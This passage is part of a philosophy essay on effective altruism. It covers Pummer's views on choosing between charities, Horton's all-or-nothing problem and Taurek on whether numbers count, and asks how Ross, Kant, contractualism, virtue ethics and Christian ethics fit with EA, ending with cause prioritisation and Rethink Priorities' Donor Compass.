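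| Gives to charity B | £6,000 | 2 |

If Mara keeps the money when she could have given it to charity B, two people die, but she can cite the £6,000 as her justification. If she gives to charity A instead of charity B, one more person dies, and she can't cite the cost because both gifts cost the same. Assuming that one more death counts as a much worse outcome, Pummer's view implies that Mara may keep the money or give it to charity B, but may not give it to charity A.

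A utilitarian would say that keeping the money is wrong too, unless the flat mattered more than two lives. Savannah Pearlman takes the judgment that it is wrong to donate to a far less effective charity as evidence of a utilitarian commitment. Pummer reaches the same judgment but accepts prerogatives, which utilitarians reject.

Pummer's conclusion has an odd consequence. Suppose one person keeps her money, another gives to charity A, and a third gives to charity B, which would save one more life for the same amount. McMahan asks whether we can believe that the second person, who has done some good, has acted wrongly while the first, who has done none, has not. Pummer replies that the rightness of an act can depend on the alternatives. Giving to charity A would be fine if charity B did not exist, but a donor who chooses A when she could have given to B has refused to save an extra life at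 no extra cost.

Pummer doubts that donors can justify giving less effectively by saying the money is theirs to spend as they like. He asks us to imagine someone who owns $1,000 and could give it away to save a life without ending up worse off overall, perhaps because she enjoys helping. Owning the money would not make it right for her to refuse. He thinks it is equally implausible that ownership could justify spending the $1,000 on saving one stranger when it could save a hundred.

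Attachment to a cause is a better excuse. Pummer counts losses to a person's projects and relationships as costs, so if Mara cares more about charity A's work, giving to the other charity would be a greater sacrifice for her. MPSA's *The Problem with Discretionary Philanthropy* describes a broader defence by Richard Miller, who thinks people may support a less urgent cause if their vision or life history makes it especially important to them. Pummer allows this when the attachment is strong and the difference in results is small. But he thinks it would be wrong to save one stranger by losing your arm if you could save a hundred by losing your arm and getting a mild sore throat. Similarly, a slight preference for charity A would not excuse Mara.

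Pummer finds the principle less plausible the more a donor has to sacrifice to choose the better option over the other. It therefore applies most clearly when she is choosing between charities working on the same cause, such as two that prevent blindness, and less clearly when the choice is between preventing blindness and fighting a disease that killed her brother.

### The all-or-nothing problem

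Joe Horton's 2017 paper *The All or Nothing Problem* describes a difficulty in this reasoning. In his example, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both your arms, or save both children at the same cost. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large. It seems wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost no more. It also sounds obvious that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. These claims together imply that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

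The same reasoning applies to Mara. If she will give to charity A but not to charity B, it seems she ought to keep her money, and then the person charity A would have saved dies. An argument for more effective giving would then discourage some existing donations.

A utilitarian avoids the problem by denying that it was permissible to do nothing. On her view, saving both children is best, saving one is next best and saving neither is worst. People who believe in prerogatives need a different solution. They could say that saving only one child is permissible, but then they would have to excuse someone who lets the other child die for no reason.

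Horton's solution is that whether you may do nothing depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite the loss of your arms as a reason not to save both. You therefore ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. Likewise, if Mara is willing to give £6,000 to charity A, she ought to give it to charity B, and if she won't, she ought to give it to charity A.

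Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sees two difficulties with Horton's solution. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who makes one goes beyond the call of duty. Second, the view implies that someone who is willing to help but in the end keeps his arms acts wrongly, while someone who was never willing to help does not.

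Pummer instead rejects Horton's principle that we ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. He imagines two buttons. One saves a hundred children, while the other saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Whichever button you press, you will fall into a pit of red-hot coals and die painfully, so you may refuse to press either. It would be wrong, though, to press the button that needlessly lets a child lose a foot. Horton's principle therefore implies that if you are not going to press the better button, you ought to let all hundred children die, which Pummer finds absurd.

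In its place he proposes *conditional permissions*. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one or neither. Similarly, Mara ought to give to charity B or keep her money, but if she has ruled out charity B, she may give to charity A. This doesn't make it right for her to rule out charity B.

If charity A were the only charity, Mara could permissibly give to it or keep her money. Once charity B exists, giving to charity A becomes wrong while keeping the money remains permissible. The solution therefore has a theoretical drawback, since it violates a condition that Amartya Sen formulated for consistent choice, on which adding an option to two acceptable ones must leave both acceptable or make both unacceptable. Utilitarians satisfy the condition because they rank every option on one scale. Pummer finds it plausible that the condition fails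 in such cases, and people who accept prerogatives have good reason to agree.

In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), he explains these verdicts by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A *requiring reason* counts towards making an act obligatory. A *permitting reason* helps to make an act permissible without helping to make it obligatory. Suppose, with invented strengths, that Mara has a requiring reason of strength 10 to save each life, and that the £6,000 cost gives her a permitting reason of strength 25 to keep the money. Charity B would save two lives, so her requiring reasons to give total 20 and she may keep the money. But if she gives to charity A instead, she saves one fewer life at the same cost. She has a requiring reason of 10 to choose B and no permitting reason to choose A, so choosing A is wrong. If charity B could save three lives, her requiring reasons would total 30 and she would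 have to give.

Igneski objects that Pummer does not explain how to measure the strength of these reasons, and asks how he can be confident that they will balance at a moderate level of giving. The objection affects how much Mara must give, since nothing determines the strengths I would have to assign to her reasons.

It matters much less for her choice between the two charities, because if they cost her the same, the verdict doesn't depend on exact strengths.

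### Do the numbers count?

In Horton's example, the person who saves both children saves the child she would have saved if she had saved only one, so nobody loses. Charities are usually different. Suppose charity A would save Daniel and charity B would save Esther and Farah. If Mara gives to B, she lets Daniel die. To conclude that she should choose B, she needs the further premise that, other things being equal, we should save two people rather than a different one. Pummer admits that the verdict is less intuitive when the groups don't overlap, but he still accepts it.

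Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected this premise. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek saw no obligation to save the five, since no one person would suffer five deaths, and said he would flip a coin to give each person an equal chance. On this view, Mara may flip a coin between the charities. Wilkinson notes in a review of *The Rules of Rescue* that people who argue for an obligation to practise effective altruism have often appealed to the impersonal good, meaning what is better overall and not just better for someone. Taurek doubted that any such comparison made sense here.

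Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) examines one of Taurek's arguments, about a case in which we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the choice belonged to the owner of the arm, he would be permitted to save his arm. Taurek held that what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do, so it can't be true that we ought to save the life. The argument is weak because it puts us in the same position as the owner. He would lose an arm by saving the other person, and we would lose nothing. People who believe in prerogatives hold that a large personal loss can justify doing less good, so they can let him keep his arm and still say that a bystander should save the life. Mara is also a bystander, since she is choosing among Daniel, Esther and Farah.

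Another reply, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, is that his view leads to inconsistent choices. For example, suppose it is always permissible to choose either side when different people are at risk. Someone could then switch from saving the five to saving David, and later to saving only four of the original five. She would end up letting the fifth person die for nobody's benefit. Taurek could avoid this by forbidding the last switch, but then he would have to let past choices affect what is permissible now.

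Non-utilitarians can also explain why numbers matter without appealing to a total. Pummer cites Tom Dougherty, who argues that we should want each stranger to survive for his or her own sake, and that someone with several equally important aims should achieve as many of them as possible. Pummer reports that the overwhelming majority of people think we should save the greater number. Someone can accept this when the harms are equal without accepting that enough headaches would outweigh a death.

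Taurek's view would make a large difference to charities. Chappell discusses an objection from the head of Oxfam GB, who said that working only where schooling is cheap would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell replies that if the same money could educate 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without help. Someone who agrees with Taurek can accept the arithmetic and deny that it determines where the money should go.

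Even so, that person sometimes has a reason to prefer the more effective charity. Suppose charities A and B would both work among the same 1,000 villagers, and nobody knows who will fall ill. A gift to A gives each villager a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved, and a gift to B gives each a 2 in 1,000 chance. Every villager would want Mara to choose B, so she can choose it without weighing two people's lives against one. This argument doesn't apply when the charities help different groups, such as blind people in America and people with trachoma in Africa.

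The most disputed case involves both numbers and distance. Igneski describes a choice between spending $6,000 to rescue one person from a pond and giving the money to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $3,000. Pummer thinks you must give to the charity and let the person in the pond drown, unless some special connection or past sacrifice permits otherwise. Igneski disagrees and expects many readers to disagree too. A non-utilitarian can agree with her and still accept Pummer's conclusion about choosing between charities. Daniel, Esther and Farah are all far away, Mara can see none of them, and other donors could help any of them, so whatever makes the pond case different gives her no reason to prefer charity A.

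## Which other moral theories can accept effective altruism, and which resist it?

Pummer's arguments begin from judgments about particular rescues, which people can share without settling on a moral theory. But many philosophers do hold a theory, some because they reject utilitarianism, and they will want to know whether effective altruism fits the reasons their theory gives them for helping people. Nearly every moral theory gives some reason to help. Philosophers disagree about what can override that reason and, above all, about whether it gets stronger as more people are helped.

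### Ross: beneficence as one duty among several

W. D. Ross's moral theory is the easiest to combine with effective altruism. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross held that we have several basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs we have done, repay kindness, see that happiness goes to those who merit it, help others, improve ourselves and not injure anyone. He called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each gives us a reason to act that other reasons can outweigh.

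Ross thought we have a duty to help others simply because we can improve their lives. He also thought it self-evident that if some things are good in themselves, we have a prima facie duty to produce as much of them as possible. So a follower of Ross who has set aside £1,000 for strangers already has a reason to look for the charity that does the most good with it.

Ross even seems to ask for more than many effective altruists do, because his list contains duties but no prerogatives to favor one's own interests. Suppose Mara has kept her promises, paid her debts and looked after her daughter. The only duty she can then weigh against doing the most good with the rest of her money is the duty to improve herself. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism doesn't require her to give any of it.

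The disagreement comes when helping strangers conflicts with a duty to someone in particular. G. E. Moore thought that the right act is whichever produces the most good, including goods other than pleasure. Ross objected that Moore treated other people only as possible beneficiaries, when they may also be our children, friends or creditors, or people we have made promises to. If Mara could do equal good by keeping her promise to the patient or by helping someone else, Ross would have no doubt that she should keep it. He would let her break a trivial promise to do a very great good. But 50 units of happiness instead of 40 is a modest gain, so a follower of Ross would probably tell her to pay for the operation.

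Ross also considered the duty not to injure people more binding than the duty to help them, so he thought it generally wrong to steal from one person to give alms to another. Effective altruists who accept moral constraints agree with him. They may be less comfortable with his duty to distribute happiness according to merit, since charity evaluators don't consider whether the people who receive bednets deserve them.

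Ross had no formula for weighing duties against each other. He thought we can only study the situation and form a considered opinion. Two of his followers could therefore agree about which charity does the most good and still disagree about how much to spend on their own children.

### Kant: how far does latitude reach?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) divided duties into perfect and imperfect ones. As Ross explained the distinction, perfect duties such as telling the truth and paying debts may never be broken to fulfill imperfect duties such as relieving distress. A Kantian fundraiser would refuse to lie to a donor even if the lie would raise enough money to save a life.

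In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant held that we have an imperfect duty to make other people's happiness one of our ends, but that no rule can fix exactly what or how much we must do for it. This latitude plainly lets Mara decide, within reason, how much to give, and lets her do more for her family than for strangers. It is less clear whether she may also give £6,000 to charity A, which would save one life, when charity B would save two with the same money.

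Kant supplies an argument against this. He warned that latitude only lets us limit one duty by another, as when love for our parents limits what we do for our neighbours, and does not let us make exceptions whenever we like. Mara has no other duty that favours charity A. Kant also thought that a rational person who wills an end wills the necessary means to it, and someone whose end is helping people seems to have a reason to use the means that help them more.

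A Kantian can answer that the end is the happiness of particular persons, and that persons have a dignity that rules out trading them against each other like goods with a price. On this view, when Mara saves Daniel instead of Esther and Farah, she serves a different end rather than serving the same end less well, and she still fulfils her duty.

That answer works only if the charities help different people. If both work among the same villagers, all of whom would want Mara to choose charity B, she cannot appeal to latitude to justify choosing A. If the charities serve different groups, she is deciding whom to help, which is the sort of decision Kant left open. Kantians can therefore accept looking for the best way to help a given group more easily than ranking causes.

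### Scanlon: claims compared one by one

Contractualists reach a strong duty to help by asking which principles people could reasonably reject, without adding up anyone's wellbeing. A child whose life £3,000 could save can reasonably reject a principle that lets Mara keep the money for a new kitchen, because the child would lose far more under that principle than Mara would lose under the opposite one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reports that Scanlon uses this reasoning to reach a Rescue Principle, which holds that it is wrong to let a person suffer something very bad when we could prevent it by making a slight or moderate sacrifice.

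Elizabeth Ashford has argued that the same reasoning can also require great sacrifices, such as giving away most of our income. Contractualists who want to require less say that Mara could reject such a principle because it would leave no room for her own projects and so fail to respect her as a person. A destitute person could answer that a principle that lets her starve doesn't respect her either. Contractualists therefore end up close to Singer on giving, and some depart from common opinion as much as he does.

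They disagree with utilitarians when many small claims compete with a large one. In an example of Scanlon's, Jones, a technician, is trapped against exposed wires in a television transmitter room and is getting very painful shocks. You can free him only by interrupting the World Cup final for some minutes. A utilitarian has to say that Jones must wait if enough millions are watching. Scanlon accepts only objections that individuals can make on their own behalf, so the viewers can't add theirs together, and no viewer's objection to missing part of a football match is as strong as Jones's objection to being left in pain. By the same reasoning, Mara should pay for the operation that relieves one patient's constant pain rather than for fifty pairs of glasses.

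Numbers can still matter when the claims are equal. Suppose one swimmer is trapped on a rock and five on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. If she tosses a coin, any of the extra people on the second rock can complain that she would have done the same had he not been there. Scanlon concludes that she should save the five. Michael Otsuka objects that this complaint has force only when considered together with the others' claims, so Scanlon has let claims combine after all.

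Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator apply the argument to charity in *If contractualism, then AMF*, a 2023 post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They ask how you could justify not helping one more very badly off stranger when you could do so just as easily: "What, after all, would you say to the +1?" Contractualists who accept this can tell Mara to choose charity B, even though Daniel dies as a result.

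Harder cases arise when the harms are serious but unequal. Parfit imagined that a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. We can give Blue 40 more years, or give all of them 5 more. Anyone who adds up years will choose to help everyone, since that gives over 5 million years rather than 40. If contractualists compare people strictly one at a time, Blue's loss of 35 years outweighs anyone else's loss of 5, and they must give Blue the 40 years. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false.

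Many contractualists respond by allowing some adding up of harms to different people. Rethink Priorities imagines a choice between saving Nora's life and saving some number of other people from permanent paraplegia. As the number rises, each additional person can demand that their presence make a difference, so at some point we ought to save the larger group. But no number of paper cuts would outweigh Nora's life, because a paper cut is too trivial to set against a death. These contractualists can accept much of how health economists compare serious illnesses and still reject calculations in which enough headaches outweigh a life.

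### Bednets, extinction and animals

Effective altruists also compare certain benefits with unlikely ones, and contractualists can make that comparison in two ways. *Ex ante* contractualists ask how much an act improves each person's prospects, given what we know beforehand. *Ex post* contractualists ask what someone will end up suffering, whoever that turns out to be, and discount the complaint by the probability that someone will have it. Scanlon favoured the ex post view in his 1998 book, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, now including Scanlon, hold either the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

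Rethink Priorities uses the ex ante view to argue for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets, over work to prevent human extinction. The argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms rather than a great many tiny ones, as in the case of Jones.
2. The same holds for chances of harm. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance, we should probably remove Amy's risk, although removing the others' would save 2 lives on average and removing hers only half a life.
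3. Donating bednets lowers the risk of death for each person who might receive one, perhaps only slightly. Work against extinction lowers the risk for many more people, but by an amount that is tiny in comparison.

Toby Ord has put the largest human-made extinction risk, apart from AI, at 1 in 30. If a donation removes one ten-thousandth of that risk, each living person's risk of dying falls by 1 in 300,000. If a bednet cuts a child's risk of dying by 1 in 500 (an invented figure), the child's claim to the bednet is roughly 600 times as strong as anyone's claim to the other donation.

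Fischer and his collaborator concede that work on AI could take priority if the risk to people now alive is high enough and we can reduce it enough. On the same invented figure, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% would need to believe the money could lower it to 9.8%. The size of the budget also matters, though they don't pursue this. A larger donation buys nets for more children without protecting each child any better, but it could further reduce everyone's risk of extinction. A billionaire could therefore have contractualist reasons to fund AI safety that Mara lacks.

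Effective altruists who want to prevent extinction also care about the people who would otherwise never live. Rethink Priorities replies that any particular future person has almost no claim, because that person will almost certainly never exist. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even a single couple could have any of about 700,000 trillion different children.

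One objection is that we owe a justification to whoever lives in the future, not to each possible person individually. The reply is that contractualists think people care about morality because they wish to justify themselves to others, and most people have no such wish about the far future. This reply is the weakest part of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a power plant that will leak radiation long after its builders have died, and it makes sense to ask whether the victims could object.

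Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, criticizes longtermism without relying on that reply. Longtermism is the view that we should often choose whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Curran assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as we do, and argues that these claims still lose. Suppose a philanthropist can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI security research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe for a country of a hundred million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would lower each citizen's risk by only 1 in 2 million, while treatment would take each patient from certain death to almost certain survival. An ex ante contractualist would therefore treat the patients.

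Curran thinks that contractualists who allow some adding up of claims must agree. She borrows a test from Alex Voorhoeve, who holds that a smaller claim can count against a larger one only if the person with the smaller claim could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller loss to save the other person from the larger one. For example, if Harry sees a child choking across a road, it would be wrong for him to stay where he is because crossing carries a very small risk of a fatal accident. So a tiny risk of death can't count against a large one.

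The ex post view looks more promising for longtermists, because 50 deaths are equally bad whoever suffers them. Curran answers that there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Either the catastrophe happens and kills a hundred million, or it doesn't and kills no one. Each citizen's complaint is about death, but it must be discounted by 99.99995%. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* adds two cases that help show when this matters. In both, the alternative is an expensive cure for one dying patient.

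| Project | Who benefits, and how much each gains | Lives saved on average | Ex ante choice | Ex post choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security research | 100 million people, 1 in 2 million less likely to die | 50 | Treat the ten patients | Treat the ten patients |
| Pill against a disease that strikes people independently | 100 million people, 1 in 20,000 less likely to die | 5,000 | Cure the one patient | Give out the pill |
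| Protection against a volcano | 10 million people, 1 in 2,000 less likely to die | 5,000 | Cure the one patient | Cure the one patient |

A longtermist could try first deciding which complaints are serious enough to count, then discounting them for probability. All hundred million citizens would then have complaints about death, which together would outweigh the patients' claims. Curran replies with the example of a flight path that would shorten many journeys but impose a tiny risk of death on an island's only inhabitant. The longtermist's method would require us to set aside every passenger's claim because the islander's claim is about death, so we could never approve the route.

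The volcano case is a problem for contractualists themselves. Most people think a government should protect a city of ten million even if one patient elsewhere goes without treatment, and Curran admits that it is hard to accept otherwise. She suggests that contractualists should judge whole programmes of disaster protection. Over enough cities and years, some volcano or flood will almost certainly strike, so officials can expect to save actual people. She doubts that anyone could run enough projects against far-future catastrophes to reach the same confidence. Strict contractualists also still have trouble justifying a programme with only a 70% chance of saving lives, though it seems worth funding. She suggests that there may be no consistent theory that protects people like Jones and also permits us to attend to catastrophic risks.

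Her pill example also raises a problem for bednets. Malaria mostly strikes children separately, and each net gives its owner a small gain, so nets resemble the pill. An ex ante contractualist should then prefer an expensive cure for one patient who will otherwise die, even if the same money spent on nets would save hundreds of children. The Rethink Priorities argument shows only that nets are better than work against extinction. An ex post contractualist would choose the nets over the cure, but the view has other difficulties. For example, someone will certainly die in a faultless traffic accident, and that person's complaint seems strong enough to forbid driving altogether.

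According to Rethink Priorities, contractualists also need not always put justice before charity. In its example, Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window, and he can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Ann has a valid claim against Bill, but he should save Carl. Rethink Priorities thinks most claims based on past injustice or shared citizenship will likewise be weaker than the claim of a child who would otherwise die of malaria.

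They are less sure about risks of extreme suffering, because reducing one person's chance of fifty years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% may matter more than reducing someone else's chance of dying now from 20% to 10%. But they think such risks are usually too unlikely to change what donors should do.

Contractualists have the least to say about farm animals, a cause on which effective altruists spend a lot of money. Scanlon's theory covers only what we owe to one another, so he leaves room for duties to animals outside it. He also suggests that a trustee could object on an animal's behalf. Even then, the case for farm animal charities would be much weaker. Campaigners stress that billions of hens live in cages, but each hen's trustee could object only to that hen's suffering, which would have to be weighed against a child's death.

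### Virtue ethics and partiality

Alice Crary rejects the whole approach. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* she grants that many members are sincere, but calls the movement "a straightforward example of moral corruption". She thinks it has succeeded because it suits the political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it tries to relieve. Her main practical example is animal advocacy, where she says charity raters favour groups they consider effective, cause others to lose funding, and press still others to change their missions to suit the measurements. An effective altruist could accept much of this, since a measure that misses what a group achieves is a poor guide to doing good.

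Crary's deeper objection is philosophical. Drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe, Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot, she argues that talk of doing the "most good" is confused. Foot's "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985) explains how it could be. Utilitarians assume that we can ask which state of affairs is best before asking what to do about it, but Foot denied that "best" has any clear sense in the first question. Benevolent people care how others fare, so they can call one outcome better than another, but benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what we may do in its name.

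If Foot is right, utilitarians can't judge what justice requires by asking which outcome is best. But her account allows a donor choosing between charities to ask the more modest question of which one would help people more, because the donor is acting out of benevolence.

Chappell's beneficentrism is therefore compatible with a virtue ethics that values helping more people. Kind people give because they care about those who need help. Someone who didn't mind whether her gift spared one person or a thousand from blindness would seem to care more about giving than about the people it helps. This argument is based on character, not total well-being. It doesn't settle how much she should give, and a virtue ethicist may also admire people who devote themselves to one village or one sick friend, and would resist the claim that they are making a mistake.

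Partialists believe that we owe more to some people than to others. Lele's *In defence of moral laxity* (2024) holds that we must promote the welfare of people we are directly engaged with, such as family, friends, co-workers and perhaps neighbours. Lele thinks that helping anyone else is good but optional, though we must still avoid harming them, because failing to benefit people is not morally equivalent to harming them.

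Lele offered this view as an objection to beneficentrism. Chappell replied that it is very worthwhile to put a tenth or more of our effort or money into doing the most good we permissibly can, and that he wasn't much interested in whether this was obligatory. Lele found little to object to in that. So they disagree far more about duty than about what is worth doing. A partialist like Lele can join MacAskill's project but not Berkey's version, which includes an obligation to contribute.

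Singer's pond is a difficult case for Lele's view. The drowning child is a stranger, so if helping strangers is optional, a passer-by who walks on does nothing wrong, which hardly anyone believes. Lele could say that coming across the child is a way of being engaged with her, but would then have to explain why an encounter matters so much more than a letter from UNICEF. Once partialists decide to help distant strangers, they also have no special reason to give inefficiently, since they are equally unconnected to all of those strangers.

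### A Christian case

Hautala points out in *Utilitarianism and Christianity* that a believer might give effectively because God commands it or because generosity is a virtue. Hautala, who writes for the group Effective Altruism for Christians, also notes that two popes have condemned utilitarianism, but that some of its first proponents were Anglicans in eighteenth-century Britain, before the secular reformers around Bentham. These Anglicans reasoned that God wants all his creatures to be happy, and that rewards and punishments after death make it in everyone's interest to help.

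Unlike utilitarians, most Christian ethicists today consider acts such as lying bad in themselves. Many also doubt that pleasure or satisfied desire is the only good, because they value love, justice and the glory of God. Hautala suggests that Christians might accept a broader idea of welfare, in which the best life is one of union with God.

If closeness to God is the greatest benefit anyone can receive, a Christian donor who wants to do the most good may conclude that she should fund missionaries before bednets. She could accept impartiality and maximisation as fully as any utilitarian, so MacAskill's definition would exclude her only if he insisted on a secular account of wellbeing.

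## Which effective altruist priorities rest on utilitarian assumptions?

A Christian who funds missionaries and an atheist who funds bednets can both be trying to do as much good as possible. They choose differently because they disagree about what is good for people. Effective altruists mostly agree that wellbeing is what matters, but they divide their money between global health, farm animals and the prevention of catastrophes. Evidence about charities can't settle that division by itself. Ranking these causes also requires assumptions about whether many small benefits can outweigh a large one, how much animals count, whether people who may never exist count, and whether to value a gamble at its average outcome (*risk neutrality*).

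### One grant, three causes

Here is an invented example. A foundation can spend the same grant in any of three ways:

- Project A saves 200 people now. Each would live another 50 years, so it adds 10,000 years of life.
- Project B improves 10 million hen-years, for instance by getting 10 million hens out of cages for a year.
- Project C cuts the risk of human extinction by one in ten million.

If hens count for nothing, B is worthless. Otherwise, B does more good than A if improving one hen's life for a year is worth more than a thousandth of a year of human life (10,000 life-years divided by 10 million hen-years), or just under nine hours.

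Project C does well even if future generations don't count. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the risk of losing them all by one in ten million saves 800 lives on average, four times as many as A. If each person saved has 40 years left, that is 32,000 life-years. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living 70 years each, and those people count too, C is worth about 7 million life-years.

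But C will almost certainly change nothing. A foundation that ignores any chance below one in a million will value it at zero.

| What the foundation assumes | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 10,000 | 0 | 32,000 | C |
| The same, but it ignores chances below one in a million | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | A |
| It ignores those chances, and a better hen-year is worth 0.01 of a human life-year | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 | B |
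| It ignores no chances, hens count as in the row above, and so do a trillion future people | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 7 million | C |

The three projects have the same effects in every row.

### Adding up benefits

The table converts every benefit into human life-years and adds them up. That step matters most for B, because each hen gains far less than a person whose life is saved. Someone who thinks no number of cured headaches could outweigh a death may think the same about the hens' gains. She will then choose A over B even if she accepts that each hen gains a hundredth of a human life-year. She might change her mind if she came to think leaving a cage is a large gain *for a hen*, and so not comparable to curing a headache.

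Rethink Priorities' Donor Compass, launched in May 2026, does this kind of calculation with real charities. It is a quiz that turns a donor's moral and factual beliefs into a suggested split between funds. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the model has to combine effects on many individuals and give each option a single number. This suits consequentialist theories, so the staff represent other theories only through proxies for what those theories would recommend. The tool therefore shows how rankings shift among donors who are willing to add up benefits, but it is much less informative about donors who aren't, such as the contractualists who favor bednets over efforts to prevent extinction.

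Rethink Priorities has also received grants from some of the organisations whose funds it scores, including Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, though it says it estimates their cost-effectiveness independently.

### How much does a hen count?

Utilitarians can be impartial between species and still not know how much wellbeing a hen has. Donor Compass separates the probability that an animal's welfare matters at all from how much it matters if it does. Suppose one hen has a 50% chance of feeling pain as a human does, and another certainly feels half as much. A risk-neutral donor would value helping them equally, but a risk-averse donor would not, because helping the first hen is a gamble.

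An example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much depends on the answer. It divides $100 million among three sets of beliefs, two of which include scepticism about unlikely benefits. Under one of these two, animals have no weight and the whole share goes to GiveWell. Under the other, preventing a year of suffering in a chicken has 0.4 times the weight of a year of human life, and the whole share goes to animal charities, half of it to campaigns against cages. With that weight, the foundation in the invented example should prefer B to A if better conditions spare each hen more than one four-hundredth of a year of suffering, or about 22 hours.

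The case for helping hens doesn't seem to depend on an unusual attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compared malaria nets with campaigns that press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The campaigns averted more than ten times as much suffering per dollar under almost every attitude to risk in the analysis. But this result relies on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how intensely hens can suffer, and if those estimates were a hundred times lower, the nets would come out ahead.

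Estimates for smaller animals differ by much more than that. When Rethink Priorities announced the tool, a reader complained that the quiz forces people to give a shrimp either no weight or at least 0.1% of the weight they give a human. He thought it reasonable to go by the number of neurons, which would put a shrimp at about one millionth of a human, a thousand times lower than the quiz's smallest nonzero option. The staff replied that the quiz is a simplification and that an advanced mode accepts any weights.

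People can care about farm animals without being utilitarians. The American philosopher Tom Regan rejected utilitarianism and argued that many animals have rights. Someone who agrees with him could support the campaign for hens as a matter of justice. She would find it much harder to accept that some number of hen-years is worth one human life.

### People who may never live

Longtermists have to believe that future people matter, that there could be very many of them, that people today can predictably affect their lives, and, if they aim to prevent extinction, that it is good for happy people to exist who otherwise wouldn't.

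Together these premises can outweigh everything else. In the first Donor Compass example, a donor with $10 million cares only about humans, is risk-neutral and counts anything that happens more than 500 years from now at 10% of its value. The whole sum goes to Sentinel Bio, a fund that works to prevent biological catastrophes, which scores about 10³¹ compared with about 20,000 for GiveWell. The donor would have to count distant effects at less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of their value for the far-future part of Sentinel Bio's score to fall to GiveWell's level.

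Staff at Rethink Priorities confirmed, in reply to a reader, that any weight meaningfully above zero on the distant future gives catastrophe funds enormous scores. Hardly anyone has a reason to choose a weight small enough to avoid this without choosing zero, so the choice is effectively whether the distant future counts at all. For their own grants, the staff use 14 sets of beliefs, some of which give the distant future no weight, so that a single answer to that question doesn't determine how all the money is split.

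A donor can resist the conclusion without denying that future people matter. Donor Compass lets her assume that a grant's effects fade over time, or that nobody can tell whether its distant effects will be good or bad, a worry philosophers call *cluelessness*. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, beliefs about cluelessness, risk and the weight of animals affect the allocation at least as much as the charities' cost-effectiveness does. The length of the benefit also matters. In one set of calculations, the risk report assumed that preventing a catastrophe does good for 10,000 to 100,000 years, which made work against extinction between five and a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best option for a risk-neutral donor. When the benefit lasted 100 to 1,000 years, that work did about as well as the campaigns for hens.

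William MacAskill's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, argues that longtermists have concentrated on whether humanity survives and neglected how good the future will be if it does. Improving the future could matter more than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future it would then have is only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value of the future is then 8% of what is possible. Removing all extinction risk would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. The example doesn't show which improvement is easier to achieve.

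People who see no value in creating extra happy lives can support the change of emphasis. They value C only for the 800 present lives it saves on average, but they can still want whoever lives in the year 2500 to live well. They must explain how an act can be good for people who would not have existed without it, since almost anything we do now changes who is born later.

Classical utilitarians hold that adding happy people makes the world better. This leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Some utilitarians avoid it by counting only people who will exist whatever we do. Someone can also want to prevent extinction for reasons unrelated to the number of happy lives. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we value now, such as cancer research, would lose its point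 if we knew humanity was about to end.

### Long shots

Suppose you can press one of two buttons. The first gives you a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and the second a 1% chance of saving 1,200. Otherwise you save nobody. The first saves 9.9 people on average and the second saves 12, so a risk-neutral person presses the second. The risk report uses this case to bring out a common doubt about that choice, since anyone who presses the second button almost certainly lets ten people die when she could have saved them.

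The report distinguishes three kinds of caution. People may dislike the risk that their own effort will achieve nothing or do harm, they may want above all to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, or they may distrust probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely.

Caution about achieving nothing counts heavily against projects to reduce extinction risk. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and gambling on saving 1,000, a risk-neutral person takes the gamble once its chance of success exceeds 1%. A fairly mildly cautious person might want at least 3%, and in one of the report's models, that much caution is enough to rule out every extinction project the analysis covered. The objection is weaker for a donor who cares about lowering the probability of catastrophe and doesn't need to be the one who averts it. For her, a project that is likely to help and unlikely to backfire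 is still worth funding, although a riskier one can turn out worse than doing nothing.

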